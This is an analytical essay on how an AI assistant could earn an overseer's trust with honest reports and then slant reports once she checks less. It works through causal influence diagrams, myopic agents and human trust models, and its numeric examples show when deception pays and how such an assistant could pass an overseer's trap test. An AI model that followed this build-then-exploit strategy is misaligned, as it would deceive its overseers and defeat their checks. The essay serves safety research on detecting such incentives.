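# How an AI could earn trust over many interactions and exploit it later, and why single-episode incentive analysis misses this

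## Incentives, episodes and trust: the concepts needed

AI systems often work for the same people over many tasks, and the people in charge tend to check the work less as good results accumulate. This is usually sensible, but it also allows a slow kind of deception, in which a system behaves well while its overseers look closely and misleads them once they have stopped. Two bodies of research are relevant. Incentive analysis, a branch of AI safety, works out what a system would gain by influencing the things and people around it. Human-factors research has studied for decades how people come to trust autopilots, ship navigation and factory controllers.

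Suppose an assistant writes a daily report for an overseer. In the first months, she checks half of the reports against their source documents. She finds them accurate and lets her check rate, the probability that she inspects any given report, fall to one in ten. The assistant gains 1 point if a slanted report (one that misleads her to the assistant's advantage) gets past her, and loses 4 points if she catches it. When she checked half the reports, a slanted one would have lost the assistant 1.5 points on average. At one check in ten, it gains the assistant half a point on average, even though the assistant's goal hasn't changed.

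Whether an analysis of the assistant's incentives would have warned of this depends on how much time the analysis covers. An analyst who looked at one report in the first month would correctly conclude that honesty benefits the assistant. Given the later check rate, the same analyst would conclude, also correctly, that deception does. Both calculations leave out the fact that the honest reports lowered the check rate. An assistant that looked far enough ahead would therefore have had a reason other than honesty to write them. In the build-then-exploit pattern, an AI behaves reliably while trust is low and deceives once trust has made deception advantageous.

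### What incentive analysis is for

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) starts from the observation that a goal and an environment together produce secondary goals. A program that plays the video game Pong for points has an incentive to send the ball where its opponent cannot reach it, and an incentive to learn where those places are. Nobody has to program these incentives in, because they follow from the scoring and the rules of the game. An analyst can work them out before the program has played, and use them to find out which parts of a system's surroundings need protection from it.

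The method's main attraction is that it does not require anyone to look inside the system. The goals of a large neural network are hard to infer from its internals, but its designers usually know what they reward it for. In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe incentives as one of several forces that shape behaviour, alongside limits on computation, the choice of learning algorithm and the interface between system and environment. The method's predictions therefore apply to capable optimisers, since a weak or half-trained system may never discover what it stands to gain.

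A policy is a rule that specifies what the agent does, or the probability of each action, for everything it might observe. "Always report honestly" is a policy, and so is "slant the report whenever the overseer checks fewer than one in five". Utility is the number that the agent's objective assigns to an outcome. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. With the points in the example, and only a single report to consider, the optimal policy is to slant the report whenever the overseer checks fewer than one in five.

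### Influence diagrams and the recommendation example

An influence diagram represents a decision problem as a graph with three kinds of nodes: decisions, which the agent makes; chance variables, whose values the environment determines; and utilities, which the agent tries to maximize. An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the agent knows the variable's value when it makes the decision. In a causal influence diagram, every other arrow means that one variable causally affects another.

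Decision analysts developed these diagrams to help people choose better. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) instead uses them to predict what a machine-learning system will do. In one example, an algorithm uses a model of a user's original opinions to choose which posts to show them. The posts are the decision and the user's clicks are the utility. The diagram also includes a variable for the user's opinions after seeing the posts.

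Posts affect clicks in two ways. People click on posts that already interest them, which is the effect the designers had in mind. Posts also change people's opinions, which changes what they click on. If emotional users are easier to predict, the algorithm can raise its click rate by showing posts that stir up strong emotions. It then has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions, meaning an incentive to influence them because doing so changes its utility. The formal test is whether a chain of arrows runs from the decision through the variable to the utility. The algorithm has no such incentive on the user's original opinions, even though different ones might give it higher utility, because posts can't change what the user thought before seeing them.

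The designers can remove the incentive by changing what they reward. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the algorithm for predicted clicks, with the predictions coming from a separately trained model of the user's preferences. Shifting the user's opinions then doesn't increase the reward. This works only if the model predicts what the user would click on if their opinions hadn't been shifted. If its predictions reflect the effect of earlier posts, the algorithm still has an incentive to manipulate the user.

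An analyst who leaves an arrow out of the diagram will miss any incentive that runs along it. The same paper describes three limits of this kind of analysis. The analyst must already know the causal relationships. The diagram alone can show that an incentive is possible, but not which of two incentives is stronger. Such diagrams are also poorly suited to causal relationships that change over time. All three limits matter for trust, which changes over time and may affect the agent's utility only long after the agent has affected that trust.

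### Episodes, discounting and short-sighted agents

How far ahead an agent looks depends first on which rewards its designers add up. The textbook treatment, as in course slides from Rose-Hulman (2020), an American engineering college, divides an agent's experience into episodes with definite ends and sums the rewards inside each one. For the report-writing assistant, an episode is one report and ends when its score is final. For tasks with no natural end, designers usually use discounting, which multiplies a reward by a factor between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. At a factor of 0.9, a reward ten steps away is worth about a third of an immediate one, and at 0.99 it is worth about nine tenths. An agent with a factor of 0.9 will therefore seldom find it worthwhile to spend ten reports preparing for a deception, whereas an agent with a factor of 0.99 loses little by waiting.

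In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes the intuitive episode from the incentivized episode. The intuitive episode is a natural-seeming unit the developers have chosen, such as a game of chess or one user's conversation with a chatbot. The incentivized episode is the span of time within which training directly pressures the system to care about consequences. The two often coincide, for instance when the environment resets between episodes and nothing done in one can affect the next. Whether they coincide depends on the details of training, so calling each conversation an episode does not guarantee that they do. Human oversight complicates this because overseers remember earlier reports, so what a system does in one episode can affect the next.

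A myopic agent counts only the reward of the current step or episode. Some researchers want to build such agents. Jan Leike and colleagues, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), point out that a myopic agent has no incentive to accept a loss now for a later gain, which removes the motive for many long-running schemes. However, the human must then plan ahead and reward each action according to where it is likely to lead. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), Koen Holtman describes a less extreme version, an agent that keeps acting indefinitely but never plans more than a fixed number of steps ahead. It will not invest in anything that pays off only beyond that horizon, such as trust that takes months to become useful.

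A myopic assistant has no motive to build trust in order to exploit it later, but some danger remains. *MONA* (2025), which proposes a training method with short horizons, cautions that an agent may stumble on the set-up for a long exploit if the set-up also scores well in the short run. Honest reports can be such a set-up, because they score well immediately and raise the overseer's trust whether or not the assistant is aiming at it. A myopic assistant could therefore reach, without planning to, a month in which slanted reports score better than honest ones. It would have no reason to bring that month about sooner, and *MONA* argues reasonably that finding an exploit by accident is much less dangerous than searching for one.

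### Trust, reliance, trustworthiness and calibration

People use "trust" to mean several things, which are distinct in the overseer's case. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the standard definition in automation research, which is the attitude that an agent, whether a machine or another person, will help achieve a person's goals when that person is uncertain and vulnerable. The uncertainty and vulnerability matter because an overseer who reads every source document herself does not depend on the assistant's honesty, so the question of trusting it hardly arises.

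Reliance is behaviour that can follow from trust, such as accepting advice or leaving work unchecked. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude that is shaped by beliefs about a machine and in turn shapes an intention, which leads to behaviour if circumstances permit. Circumstances often interfere. An overseer with forty other reports to read may approve a distrusted assistant's work without checking it, and one with a legal duty to audit may inspect the work of an assistant she trusts completely. Another widely used definition, from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman in 1995, puts trust one stage later, as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions. *Trust Us*, a paper that compares the two definitions, reconciles them by treating this willingness as the result of weighing the attitude against the perceived risk. The order matters for incentive analysis because the assistant's score depends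 on whether the overseer checks its work, so her trust affects the score only through her reliance.

Trustworthiness is a property of the system, not of the person judging it. Mayer and colleagues divide it into ability, integrity and benevolence. Lee and See draw a similar distinction for machines between how well a machine performs, how it works and what its purpose is. Purpose, for them, includes whether the trusted party has a motive to lie. With an autopilot, ability matters most. With an assistant that might slant its reports, ability doesn't guarantee honesty, and a long run of accurate reports is much better evidence of ability than of honesty.

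Calibration is the match between trust and actual reliability. Lee and See call trust that exceeds a system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. They link overtrust to misuse and cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its crew failed to step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned. Operators in some paper mills distrusted automated controllers and rejected them, losing much of the benefit. Trust can also be appropriate at one moment without being calibrated over time. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) uses "appropriate" only for trust that equals the system's actual trustworthiness, and associates "calibrated" with trust that changes as the interaction goes on.

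Reliability also depends on conditions. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a study of how lay users respond when they learn a model's limitations, ties calibration to the conditions that users encounter. This makes the overseer's task difficult, because her evidence comes from months in which she checked half the reports, and the assistant now works almost unchecked. If its conduct depends on the check rate, her trust may have been fully justified under the old conditions and still be far too high for the new ones.

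In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Alon Jacovi and colleagues count trust in an AI as warranted only when the system's trustworthiness causes it. They contrast this with a sociological approach that judges trust by its outcome. Their causal definition excludes trust won by a friendly interface or by luck. It does not clearly exclude the overseer's trust in the assistant, because the assistant's accurate reports did cause that trust. Jacovi and colleagues also assume that an AI has no real intent and that its capabilities are well defined. An assistant whose honesty varies with the odds of detection challenges both assumptions.

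### Trust as a hidden quantity

Researchers call trust latent because nobody can observe it directly. They infer it from questionnaires, from behaviour such as how often a person follows a machine's advice, or from bodily signals. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, list earlier attempts to estimate it from brain activity, skin response and eye movements. These measures can disagree, since people may report one level of trust and act on another. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) criticises researchers for often using the same measure, the number of times a user goes along with the AI, for both calibrated trust and appropriate reliance. A finding that trust rose may therefore mean only that people checked the AI less.

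The overseer's trust state is this hidden quantity. It carries over from one episode to the next and changes with the assistant's record. The assistant cannot see it either. At most, it can see how often she queries a report or asks for sources, and it would have to estimate the rest.

Earned trust is still useful. Lee and See observe that trust takes the place of supervision where direct observation is impractical, and an overseer who could never check less would gain little from an assistant. The problem arises when the overseer's trust stays the same after the assistant's conduct changes. Lee and See use the term "temporal specificity" for how closely trust follows a machine's moment-to-moment changes; when it is low, trust reflects only the machine's long-run behavior. If the overseer checks one report in ten, an average of nine slanted reports will go through before she inspects one.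 Until then, unless something else gives the assistant away, her evidence looks the same as it did in the months when the assistant was honest.

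## Why an analysis of one episode cannot see trust as a means

Until one of her checks catches a slanted report, the overseer cannot tell that the assistant's conduct has changed. She could get an earlier warning from an analysis of the assistant's incentives, because that analysis starts from what the assistant stands to gain rather than from its record. The warning appears only if the analyst's diagram shows the assistant's reports affecting her trust, and her trust affecting a score that counts toward the assistant's objective. Both requirements follow from the formal definition of an instrumental control incentive.

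### The definition and the path test

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues define the incentive by comparing what the agent gets with what it would have got if one variable had come out differently. Let D be the agent's decision, X the variable in question and U the agent's total utility. X(d) is the value that X would have taken if the agent had chosen d instead. U(X(d)) is the utility that results when the agent's actual decision stands in every other respect and only X takes the value X(d). Given its observations o, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, some alternative d makes these two expected values differ:

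E[U(X(d)) | o] ≠ E[U | o]

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the same work, illustrates the comparison with a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online. Her choice affects test results both directly and through attendance. Suppose she keeps the lecture offline. The comparison is then between the students' actual results and the results they would get with no online lecture but with the attendance that an online lecture would have produced. If the two differ, the lecturer has an incentive to control attendance.

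The path test looks for a chain of arrows from the decision D through the variable X to a utility. If no chain leads from D to X, then X(d) is the same as X whatever d is, and swapping one for the other changes nothing. If no chain leads from X to a utility, the agent's utility is the same whatever value X takes. In both cases the two expected values are equal, so there is no incentive, whatever numbers the model uses. For a complete chain, Carey and colleagues construct a model in which every variable along the chain copies the one before it, so that the utility equals the decision. This proves only that some set of numbers would produce the incentive.

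### One report

The diagram for a single report has four variables: the overseer's trust, whether she checks, what the assistant reports, and the score.

trust → check → score ← report

Her trust in the assistant was fixed in earlier months, so no arrow in the diagram leads into it. The only chain from the report goes straight to the score. The test therefore shows no instrumental control incentive on trust, which is correct for this diagram because today's report cannot change the trust she already had.

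Suppose now that an honest report earns 1 point whether or not the overseer checks it. A slanted report earns 4 points if she doesn't check it and loses 3 points if she does. She checks 80% of reports when her trust is low and 20% when it is high. At low trust, a slanted report averages 0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = −1.6 points, so the assistant does better by being honest. At high trust, it averages 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 3 = 2.6 points, so the assistant does better by slanting.

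The assistant would thus gain 1.6 points if somebody else raised her trust from low to high. An older measure, the value of control, captures this gain. It is the most that a decision-maker should pay a hypothetical wizard to control a variable on their behalf, and it requires only a causal chain from the variable to the utility, which trust has. Carey and colleagues object that this measure overstates what shapes behaviour, because a chess program would always count as having an incentive for its opponent to resign immediately, even if it had no way to bring that about. Their definition also requires that the decision can affect the variable. This excludes the resignation and, in a one-report diagram, trust as well.

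Removing trust is justified only if the diagram is complete. In their 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues say that variables an agent's decisions cannot affect are like gravity, which we might wish were weaker but cannot change. They add that a model is often an approximation, and that an agent may find an influence its designers left out of the model. The one-report diagram treats the overseer's trust as something the agent cannot change, although each report she reads may change it.

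### Two reports

Now add a second report, with its own check and score, and a new variable for the trust with which the overseer receives it. The first report affects this later trust, which gives a chain that the smaller diagram did not have:

first report → later trust → second check → second score

The diagram has a path from a decision through later trust to a utility, so the assistant can have an instrumental control incentive on later trust. No arrow leads into her initial trust, so the assistant still has no incentive to control it.

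The theorem covers diagrams with one decision, but this one has two. Everitt and colleagues mention two ways to handle this. An analyst can treat the choice of a whole policy as a single decision. This is correct, but it makes everything the policy affects a consequence of the same choice, so the analyst cannot tell which report built the trust. Or the analyst can specify a policy for the second report in advance. The second report then behaves like a chance variable that responds to trust by a known rule, and the first report is the only decision left. For this method they cite Shachter's *Decisions and Dependence in Influence Diagrams* (2016), which examines how variables depend on one another when the agent makes every decision optimally given the information it has at the time.

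The optimal rules are usually found by working backwards. *Solving Influence Diagrams using HUGIN, Shafer-Shenoy and Lazy Propagation* (2013) updates each decision's policy once, from the last to the first. This works because the policies assumed for earlier decisions do not affect which policy is best for a later one. *Three new sensitivity analysis methods for influence diagrams* (2012) points out that the later policies therefore remain optimal when an analyst changes an earlier decision. If the assistant can tell how far the overseer trusts it, its optimal rule for the second report is to slant the report when trust is high and be honest when trust is low.

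Suppose that her trust starts low, that an honest first report raises it, and that a slanted one leaves it low. The possible plans then have these expected totals:

| First report | Later trust | Second report | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | High | Slanted | 1 + 2.6 = 3.6 |
| Honest | High | Honest | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Slanted | Low | Honest | −1.6 + 1 = −0.6 |
| Slanted | Low | Slanted | −1.6 − 1.6 = −3.2 |

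The best plan is the build-then-exploit pattern, which earns 3.6 points. To apply the definition, we keep the first report honest but set later trust to the low value it would have had after a slanted report. The first report still earns 1 point. Under its rule for the second report, the assistant is honest when trust is low, which earns another 1. The total is 2 instead of 3.6, so the assistant has an instrumental control incentive on later trust. The difference of 1.6 points is its trust leverage, the extra value it can obtain because its actions change trust.

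This example assumes, in the overseer's favor, that a slanted report leaves her trust low even when she fails to catch it. If an undetected slanted report raised her trust as much as an honest one, slanting first and then following the best rule would be worth −0.28 points in total. The assistant would still do far better by starting with an honest report.

The choice of the filled-in rule matters much more. If the analyst assumes that the second report will be honest whatever happens, that report earns 1 point at either level of trust. Both sides of the comparison then come to 2, and the incentive disappears even though every arrow is still in place. With this scoring, the assistant has a reason to build trust only because it will later abuse that trust. An analyst who examines early reports on the assumption that later ones will be honest will therefore miss the incentive that the analysis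 should detect.

Some theory does handle several decisions directly. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt) proves a complete graphical test for soluble diagrams with several decisions, but the test concerns what an agent would gain by observing a variable, not by influencing one.

The first report doesn't help the overseer distinguish an assistant committed to honesty from a patient one that plans to slant the second report, because both would write the first honestly. If she thought the two equally likely before reading it, she should still think so afterward. Even so, her trust may be reasonable, because an honest report is evidence against an assistant that slants every report.

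### Where the incentive goes missing

An analysis can lose the incentive to build trust for three different reasons, and each calls for a different repair.

The analyst may leave trust out of the diagram. If the overseer has been checking 80% of reports, it is natural to enter 80% as a constant. The diagram then has no trust variable, so the analyst never asks whether there is an incentive on trust, and nothing looks wrong. The path test can't catch this omission because it applies to whatever diagram the analyst supplies. Where the structure is uncertain, Everitt and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis for several possible structures, which takes little effort. For an assistant with a regular overseer, at least one of those structures should make the check rate depend on past reports.

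A more careful analyst may include trust as a fixed input, as in the one-report diagram, but this leaves out the decision's effect on trust. This error can be harder to notice than leaving trust out, because the analyst seems to have considered trust and found no problem. An arrow from the report back to the existing trust variable would not fix it, because that variable represents the recipient's trust before the report arrived. The diagram needs a separate variable for her trust afterwards.

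Finally, the analyst may stop counting utility when the episode ends. The diagram can show that the first report raises later trust and that later trust reduces later checks, yet contain no incentive to raise trust if only the first score counts. The recommendation example depends on the same choice. In the version by Carey and colleagues, the algorithm maximizes clicks "over some time window", and if that window closed before the user's opinions changed, the algorithm would gain nothing by changing them.

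Cutting utility off in this way can be correct. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) uses influence diagrams to describe the causal structure that a learning algorithm optimizes, and notes that this may differ from the true one. A diagram without later scores is accurate for a myopic assistant, even though the assistant's reports do change later trust, but it is wrong for a patient one. Developers can't tell which kind they have by scoring reports one at a time, because that depends on whether training has given the assistant a stake in later episodes.

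The three faults can also occur together. An analyst who adds trust and draws the arrow from the first report, but counts only the first score, will still find no incentive.

### Repeating the analysis at every level of trust

A defender of one-episode analysis could reply that the longer diagram is unnecessary because, even if trust is fixed within an episode, the analyst can repeat the calculation for each possible level of trust.

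By studying one episode, the analyst can still give the overseer an important warning. At a check rate of c, a slanted report is worth 4 − 7c points, so the assistant will have reason to deceive her whenever c is below 3/7, or about 43%, because honesty is worth only 1 point. One episode is also enough to find what Everitt and colleagues call a response incentive, which means that every optimal policy changes its behaviour when a given variable changes. An assistant that can see signs of the overseer's trust has a response incentive on that trust. By comparing the best scores at high and low trust, the analyst can even work out that high trust is worth 1.6 points to the assistant.

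However, none of these calculations includes an action that changes trust, so they don't show whether the assistant can raise it or what it would give up to do so. They can also predict the wrong behaviour. Suppose there is a middle level of trust at which the overseer checks 40% of reports. A slanted report is then worth 1.2 points and an honest one 1 point, so the one-episode analysis predicts that any assistant out for points will slant. A myopic assistant does, but a patient one also considers how its report will change trust. If its next honest report would bring high trust and slanting would return it to low trust, it can expect 1 + 2.6 = 3.6 points from honesty and 1.2 + 1 = 2.2 from slanting. It therefore gives up 0.2 points now and reports honestly.

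An overseer who relied on the one-episode prediction might lower her check rate to 40% as a trap, see an honest report, and wrongly conclude that the assistant doesn't slant its reports for gain. Apart from an honest assistant, the one most likely to pass her test is a patient one that reports honestly now so that it can exploit her trust later.

To tell these two apart, she would need to know why the assistant was honest. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define intention for this purpose. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if another action would have been just as good for it, had that action also been guaranteed to bring about the outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants intending to make them grow, because she wouldn't bother if they were certain to grow anyway. An incentive concerns what optimal policies could gain by influencing a variable,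 while an intention concerns the agent's reasons for the policy it chose. Ward and colleagues prove that the same path test applies to both, though their results, too, cover only a single decision.

Their definition separates the patient assistant from the honest one at the middle level of trust. If high trust were certain to follow either report, the patient assistant would slant the first report too and score 1.2 + 2.6 = 3.8 points, so it was honest in order to raise her trust. An assistant committed to honesty would still give the honest report.

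At low trust, the patient assistant has two reasons to report honestly, because honesty raises later trust and also scores better today. Guaranteeing high later trust would not be enough to make it slant its first report, because slanting would still bring only −1.6 + 2.6 = 1 point in total. Ward and colleagues allow for such cases by asking whether an outcome belongs to a smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed together, would make the alternative as good. Later trust belongs to such a set here, along with the first report's score, so the patient assistant still intends to raise trust. An observer would find this intention harder to detect, because fixing trust alone leaves the assistant's behaviour unchanged.

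In principle, an experimenter can look for an intention by guaranteeing an outcome and watching whether the agent's behaviour changes. Ward and colleagues tried this in short exchanges with the language model GPT-4. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, the model told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, it answered the question about aspirin instead. The method assumes that the experimenter and the agent share the same causal picture of the situation, and that the experimenter can make enough such changes to it. Guaranteeing an overseer's future trust, and getting the assistant to believe the guarantee, is much harder than adding a sentence to a prompt.

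The analyst could fix the one-episode method by recording how each report changes the overseer's level of trust. The method would then model many episodes, which its defender hoped to avoid.

### Honest work passes the same test

The two-report diagram has the opposite weakness, because it also flags trust that an assistant earns and never abuses. Suppose an assistant will always report honestly, but loses half a point to delays each time it is checked. Its second report is then worth 0.6 points at low trust and 0.9 at high trust. This assistant has an instrumental control incentive on the overseer's trust, through the same chain of arrows as an assistant that plans to deceive her. A test that treated this chain as a sign of bad faith would also fail most good employees.

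The definition also requires the two expected values to differ, but doesn't specify which is larger. If the scoring gave an honest assistant a bonus for every report that passed a check, the assistant would gain from more checks, and so from being trusted less, but the diagram would have the same arrows.

The diagram also doesn't show how large an incentive is, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge in *Agent Incentives*. In their 2019 paper, they note that a graph may permit an incentive that the actual probabilities don't produce. They are partly reassured by a theorem about a related graphical property, which suggests that almost all probability distributions would produce an incentive where the graph permits one. This is less reassuring when people have set the probabilities on purpose. For example, if an overseer must audit exactly half of all reports, her check rate doesn't depend on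 how much she trusts the assistant. The analyst should then delete the arrow between trust and check rate, but would have to know about the rule to do so.

Carey and colleagues caution that the absence of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable acts as a proxy for it. For example, if a myopic assistant's score for today's report included the overseer's satisfaction rating, the assistant would have an incentive to please her but none to gain her trust. If whatever pleases her also makes her trust it more, it would behave much as if it had an incentive to gain her trust too.

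The method also assumes perfect rationality, which Everitt and colleagues call almost always unrealistic but defend as the limit that increasingly intelligent systems approach. They add that incentives often depend as much on an agent's beliefs as on the facts. An assistant that doesn't know its overseer remembers earlier reports has no reason to build trust with her, while one that wrongly believes she remembers them may try to build it. The method also assumes that agents reason about what their actions cause. Analyzing an agent that also treated its own choice as evidence about things it doesn't cause would require a different theory.

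Influence diagrams are also awkward when one event determines which later events can happen. If the overseer dismisses the assistant when she catches it slanting a report, some futures contain a second report and others don't. An analyst can add a "no second report" outcome with a score of zero, but each such case makes the diagram clumsier. Everitt and colleagues recommend decision trees for these situations, which draw each possible future as its own branch and quickly grow large.

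## How trust follows a track record and what it changes in an overseer's behaviour

The two-report example rests on the assumptions that an honest report raises the overseer's trust and that she checks less once her trust is high. Researchers who study how people work with robots and automated plants have measured both effects and written equations for them. Their models have an input (what the person sees the machine do), an update rule (how each result changes trust), and an output (what the person then does, such as stepping in or leaving the machine alone). The models differ on how much a long good record preserves trust in a machine that starts to fail, which affects how long an assistant could profit from slanting its reports.

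### What the overseer counts as a success

The simplest models of trust record each task as a success or a failure. Guo and Yang (2020) do this in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, and note as a limitation that the person must learn the result immediately after the task. This is realistic for a drone that either spots a target or misses it. But an overseer who hasn't checked a report doesn't know whether it was a success. She can leave it out of the record or count it as a success because nothing looked wrong.

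A person's own actions can also determine what evidence she gets. In *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024), people supervised a simulated robot that collected objects from grocery shelves. They could let the robot try or take over first. The paper's model counts every takeover as a bad experience, on the assumption that the supervisor expected the robot to fail. A distrustful supervisor can therefore keep having bad experiences with a robot that never gets the chance to succeed. By contrast, an overseer who checks an honest report gets a confirmed success. An assistant can therefore build trust even under heavy checking, though not if the overseer writes all the reports herself.

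The robot could also ask for help, which Mangalindan and colleagues counted as a good experience if obstacles made the object hard to reach and a bad one if it was easy to reach. Their fitted model suggests that asking for help with hard objects can raise trust. An assistant might similarly gain trust by admitting that it can't resolve a contradiction between two source documents.

None of these inputs distinguishes a mistake from a deception. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) assume in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* that people don't expect a robot to deceive them on purpose, so trust depends mainly on how capable it seems. Xu (2016) told participants in *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots* to leave the robot's intentions out of their trust ratings. These models may predict the overseer's reaction well if she catches a slanted report and takes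 it for an error. If she realizes that the assistant meant to mislead her, she also has reason to doubt every earlier report she didn't check. The models can't represent that doubt because they never revise a past success.

### Linear models of trust

In 1992, John Lee and Neville Moray published an early model of how trust changes, based on people running a simulated pasteurization plant. As Guo and Yang describe it, the model calculates present trust from trust a moment earlier, the performance of the task and the occurrence of faults. A simplified version is:

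trust now = a × previous trust + b × performance − c × fault

The coefficient a, between 0 and 1, determines how much trust carries over from one trial to the next. If a is 0.6, a fault that lowers trust by 10 points still lowers it by 6 points one trial later and by about 2 points three trials later. Experiments on the same kind of plant in Lee's 1992 doctoral dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, showed similarly gradual changes, with both brief and continuous faults affecting operators' trust over several trials.

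With fixed coefficients, a long run of successes can raise trust to its ceiling, but a fault lowers trust by the same amount after 400 good trials as after 4.

OPTIMo, which Anqi Xu and Gregory Dudek published in 2015, also updates trust linearly, but treats it as a hidden quantity. It is a dynamic Bayesian network, meaning a graph of variables that repeats at each time step, with probabilities attached to its arrows. At every step, it assigns a probability to each possible level of trust between 0 and 1. It first predicts how the robot's latest performance will have changed trust:

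expected trust = previous trust + constant + weight × performance + weight × change in performance

It then compares this prediction with what the person did. If the person took over the steering, for example, lower levels of trust become more probable. The person can also press a button to signal that their trust has risen or fallen, or rate their trust on a scale. OPTIMo thus treats behaviour as both a result of trust and evidence about it.

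Xu collected data from 21 robotics researchers, who supervised a simulated drone as it followed coastlines, roads and other boundaries. Each completed ten sessions of about a minute. He fitted a separate model to each person's first five sessions and tested it on the other five. For one participant whose results he gives in detail, the typical error in predicting trust ratings was 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, though the test included only five ratings. The model was also right 72% of the time about whether that person was intervening.

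In the linear model fitted to this participant, trust can recover quickly. Three seconds of good performance raised trust by 0.0064, while the first three seconds of a failure lowered it by 0.0118. Because the model also raises trust when performance improves, six seconds of good performance were enough to make up for a three-second lapse.

### A model that counts experience

Guo and Yang instead keep two running totals, alpha (α) for good experience and beta (β) for bad experience. A success adds an amount w_s to alpha, and a failure adds w_f to beta. The two totals define a Beta distribution, a probability curve over values from 0 to 1, which represents the person's trust. Its average is:

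expected trust = α / (α + β)

The starting totals represent the person's attitude before seeing the machine work. Suppose that the overseer starts with both totals at 2, so that her trust is 0.5, and that w_s is 1 and w_f is 2. A single failure then has these effects after a short record and a long one:

| Record so far | Totals (α, β) | Trust | Trust after one failure | Successes needed to regain the old level |
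|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 successes | (6, 2) | 0.75 | 0.60 | 6 |
| 36 successes | (38, 2) | 0.95 | about 0.905 | 38 |

If T is trust before the failure, the failure lowers it by T × w_f / (α + β + w_f). A long record makes the denominator large, so the same failure lowers trust less. Returning to T then takes (w_f / w_s) × T / (1 − T) successes, a number that rises steeply as T approaches 1.

A long record therefore makes a failure less damaging but slower to repair. For the assistant, the smaller damage matters more, because it doesn't need to get back to exactly 0.95. Even after the failure, the overseer's trust in it is 0.905, well above the 0.75 it had after four successes. The slow repair would matter only if the overseer gave it a privilege at 0.95 that she withheld at 0.90.

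*Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Yang and Shi, 2023) names three properties of the model: continuity, negativity bias and stabilization. Continuity means that present trust depends on previous trust. Negativity bias means that failures usually affect trust more than successes do, and Guo and Yang found that w_f was larger than w_s for most people. The difference grows when trust is high, because the person already expects success and learns little from another one. In the example, at a trust of 0.95, another success adds about 0.001, while a failure removes 0.045.

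Stabilization means that trust settles as experience accumulates. If a machine succeeds a fraction r of the time, expected trust approaches:

r × w_s / (r × w_s + (1 − r) × w_f)

With the weights in the example, a person's trust in a machine that succeeds 90% of the time settles at 0.82. Because she gives failures double weight, her trust stays below the machine's success rate however long she works with it.

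The formula also shows why the overseer's treatment of unchecked reports matters. Suppose the assistant slants every report, and the overseer always checks one in ten and counts every unchecked report as a success. She then sees nine apparent successes for each failure, and her trust settles at 0.82, just as it would for an honest assistant that made a visible mistake in one report out of ten. If she always checked half the reports, her trust would settle at 0.33.

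### How well the models predict trust

Guo and Yang tested their model on data from 39 people. Each person controlled four simulated drones in 100 trials while looking for threats in the drones' images, with automatic alerts that were 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. They rated their trust after every trial. To predict one person's ratings, the model learned typical values from the other 38, then adjusted them using that person's first ten ratings and one rating in every ten after that.

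Guo and Yang's model predicted trust with an average error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for Lee and Moray's model and 0.139 for OPTIMo. To give all three models the same information, Guo and Yang let them use only the machine's performance history. This put OPTIMo at a disadvantage because it normally relies on interventions to correct its estimates. Xu reports that the full version of OPTIMo predicted trust more accurately than several earlier models.

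The Beta model's error also rose when it was corrected less often, from 0.059 with a rating every second trial to 0.085 with a rating every 25 trials. An assistant that had to infer its overseer's trust without ever asking her would probably do worse.

### Does a long record soften a failure?

Guo and Yang attribute their model's advantage partly to how it accounts for experience. Most participants' trust changed a lot in the early trials and then settled, a pattern that a linear rule with fixed coefficients doesn't reproduce well.

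Chen and colleagues asked 222 people online to watch a robot clear five objects from a table and to answer four questions about their trust after each one. The higher a person's trust was, the more of it they lost when the robot failed. This doesn't contradict the Beta model, because nobody in the study had a long record to go on, and the model makes the same prediction for people with equal amounts of experience. If the model's two totals add up to 8, a failure lowers trust by 0.10 from a starting level of 0.5, and by 0.15 from 0.75. In the model, a failure lowers trust less when a person has more experience, so high trust without much experience is fragile.

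A later experiment by Chen and colleagues also supports this reading, since the same success raised trust more when it came early in the task. They also cite work by Munjal Desai and others in which early robot failures left trust much lower than later failures did.

In a model with only two levels of trust, a long record matters less. In the version that Mangalindan and colleagues fitted, each kind of experience has a fixed probability of moving a person between low and high trust. After enough successes, the probability of high trust levels off, so a failure after 200 successes does about as much damage as a failure after 20.

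None of these experiments tests how people respond when a machine with a long good record changes its conduct, which is the question that matters most to the overseer. Guo and Yang assume that the machine's ability stays constant, and their participants completed all 100 trials in about an hour, so applying their model to months of accurate reports means extrapolating well beyond the data.

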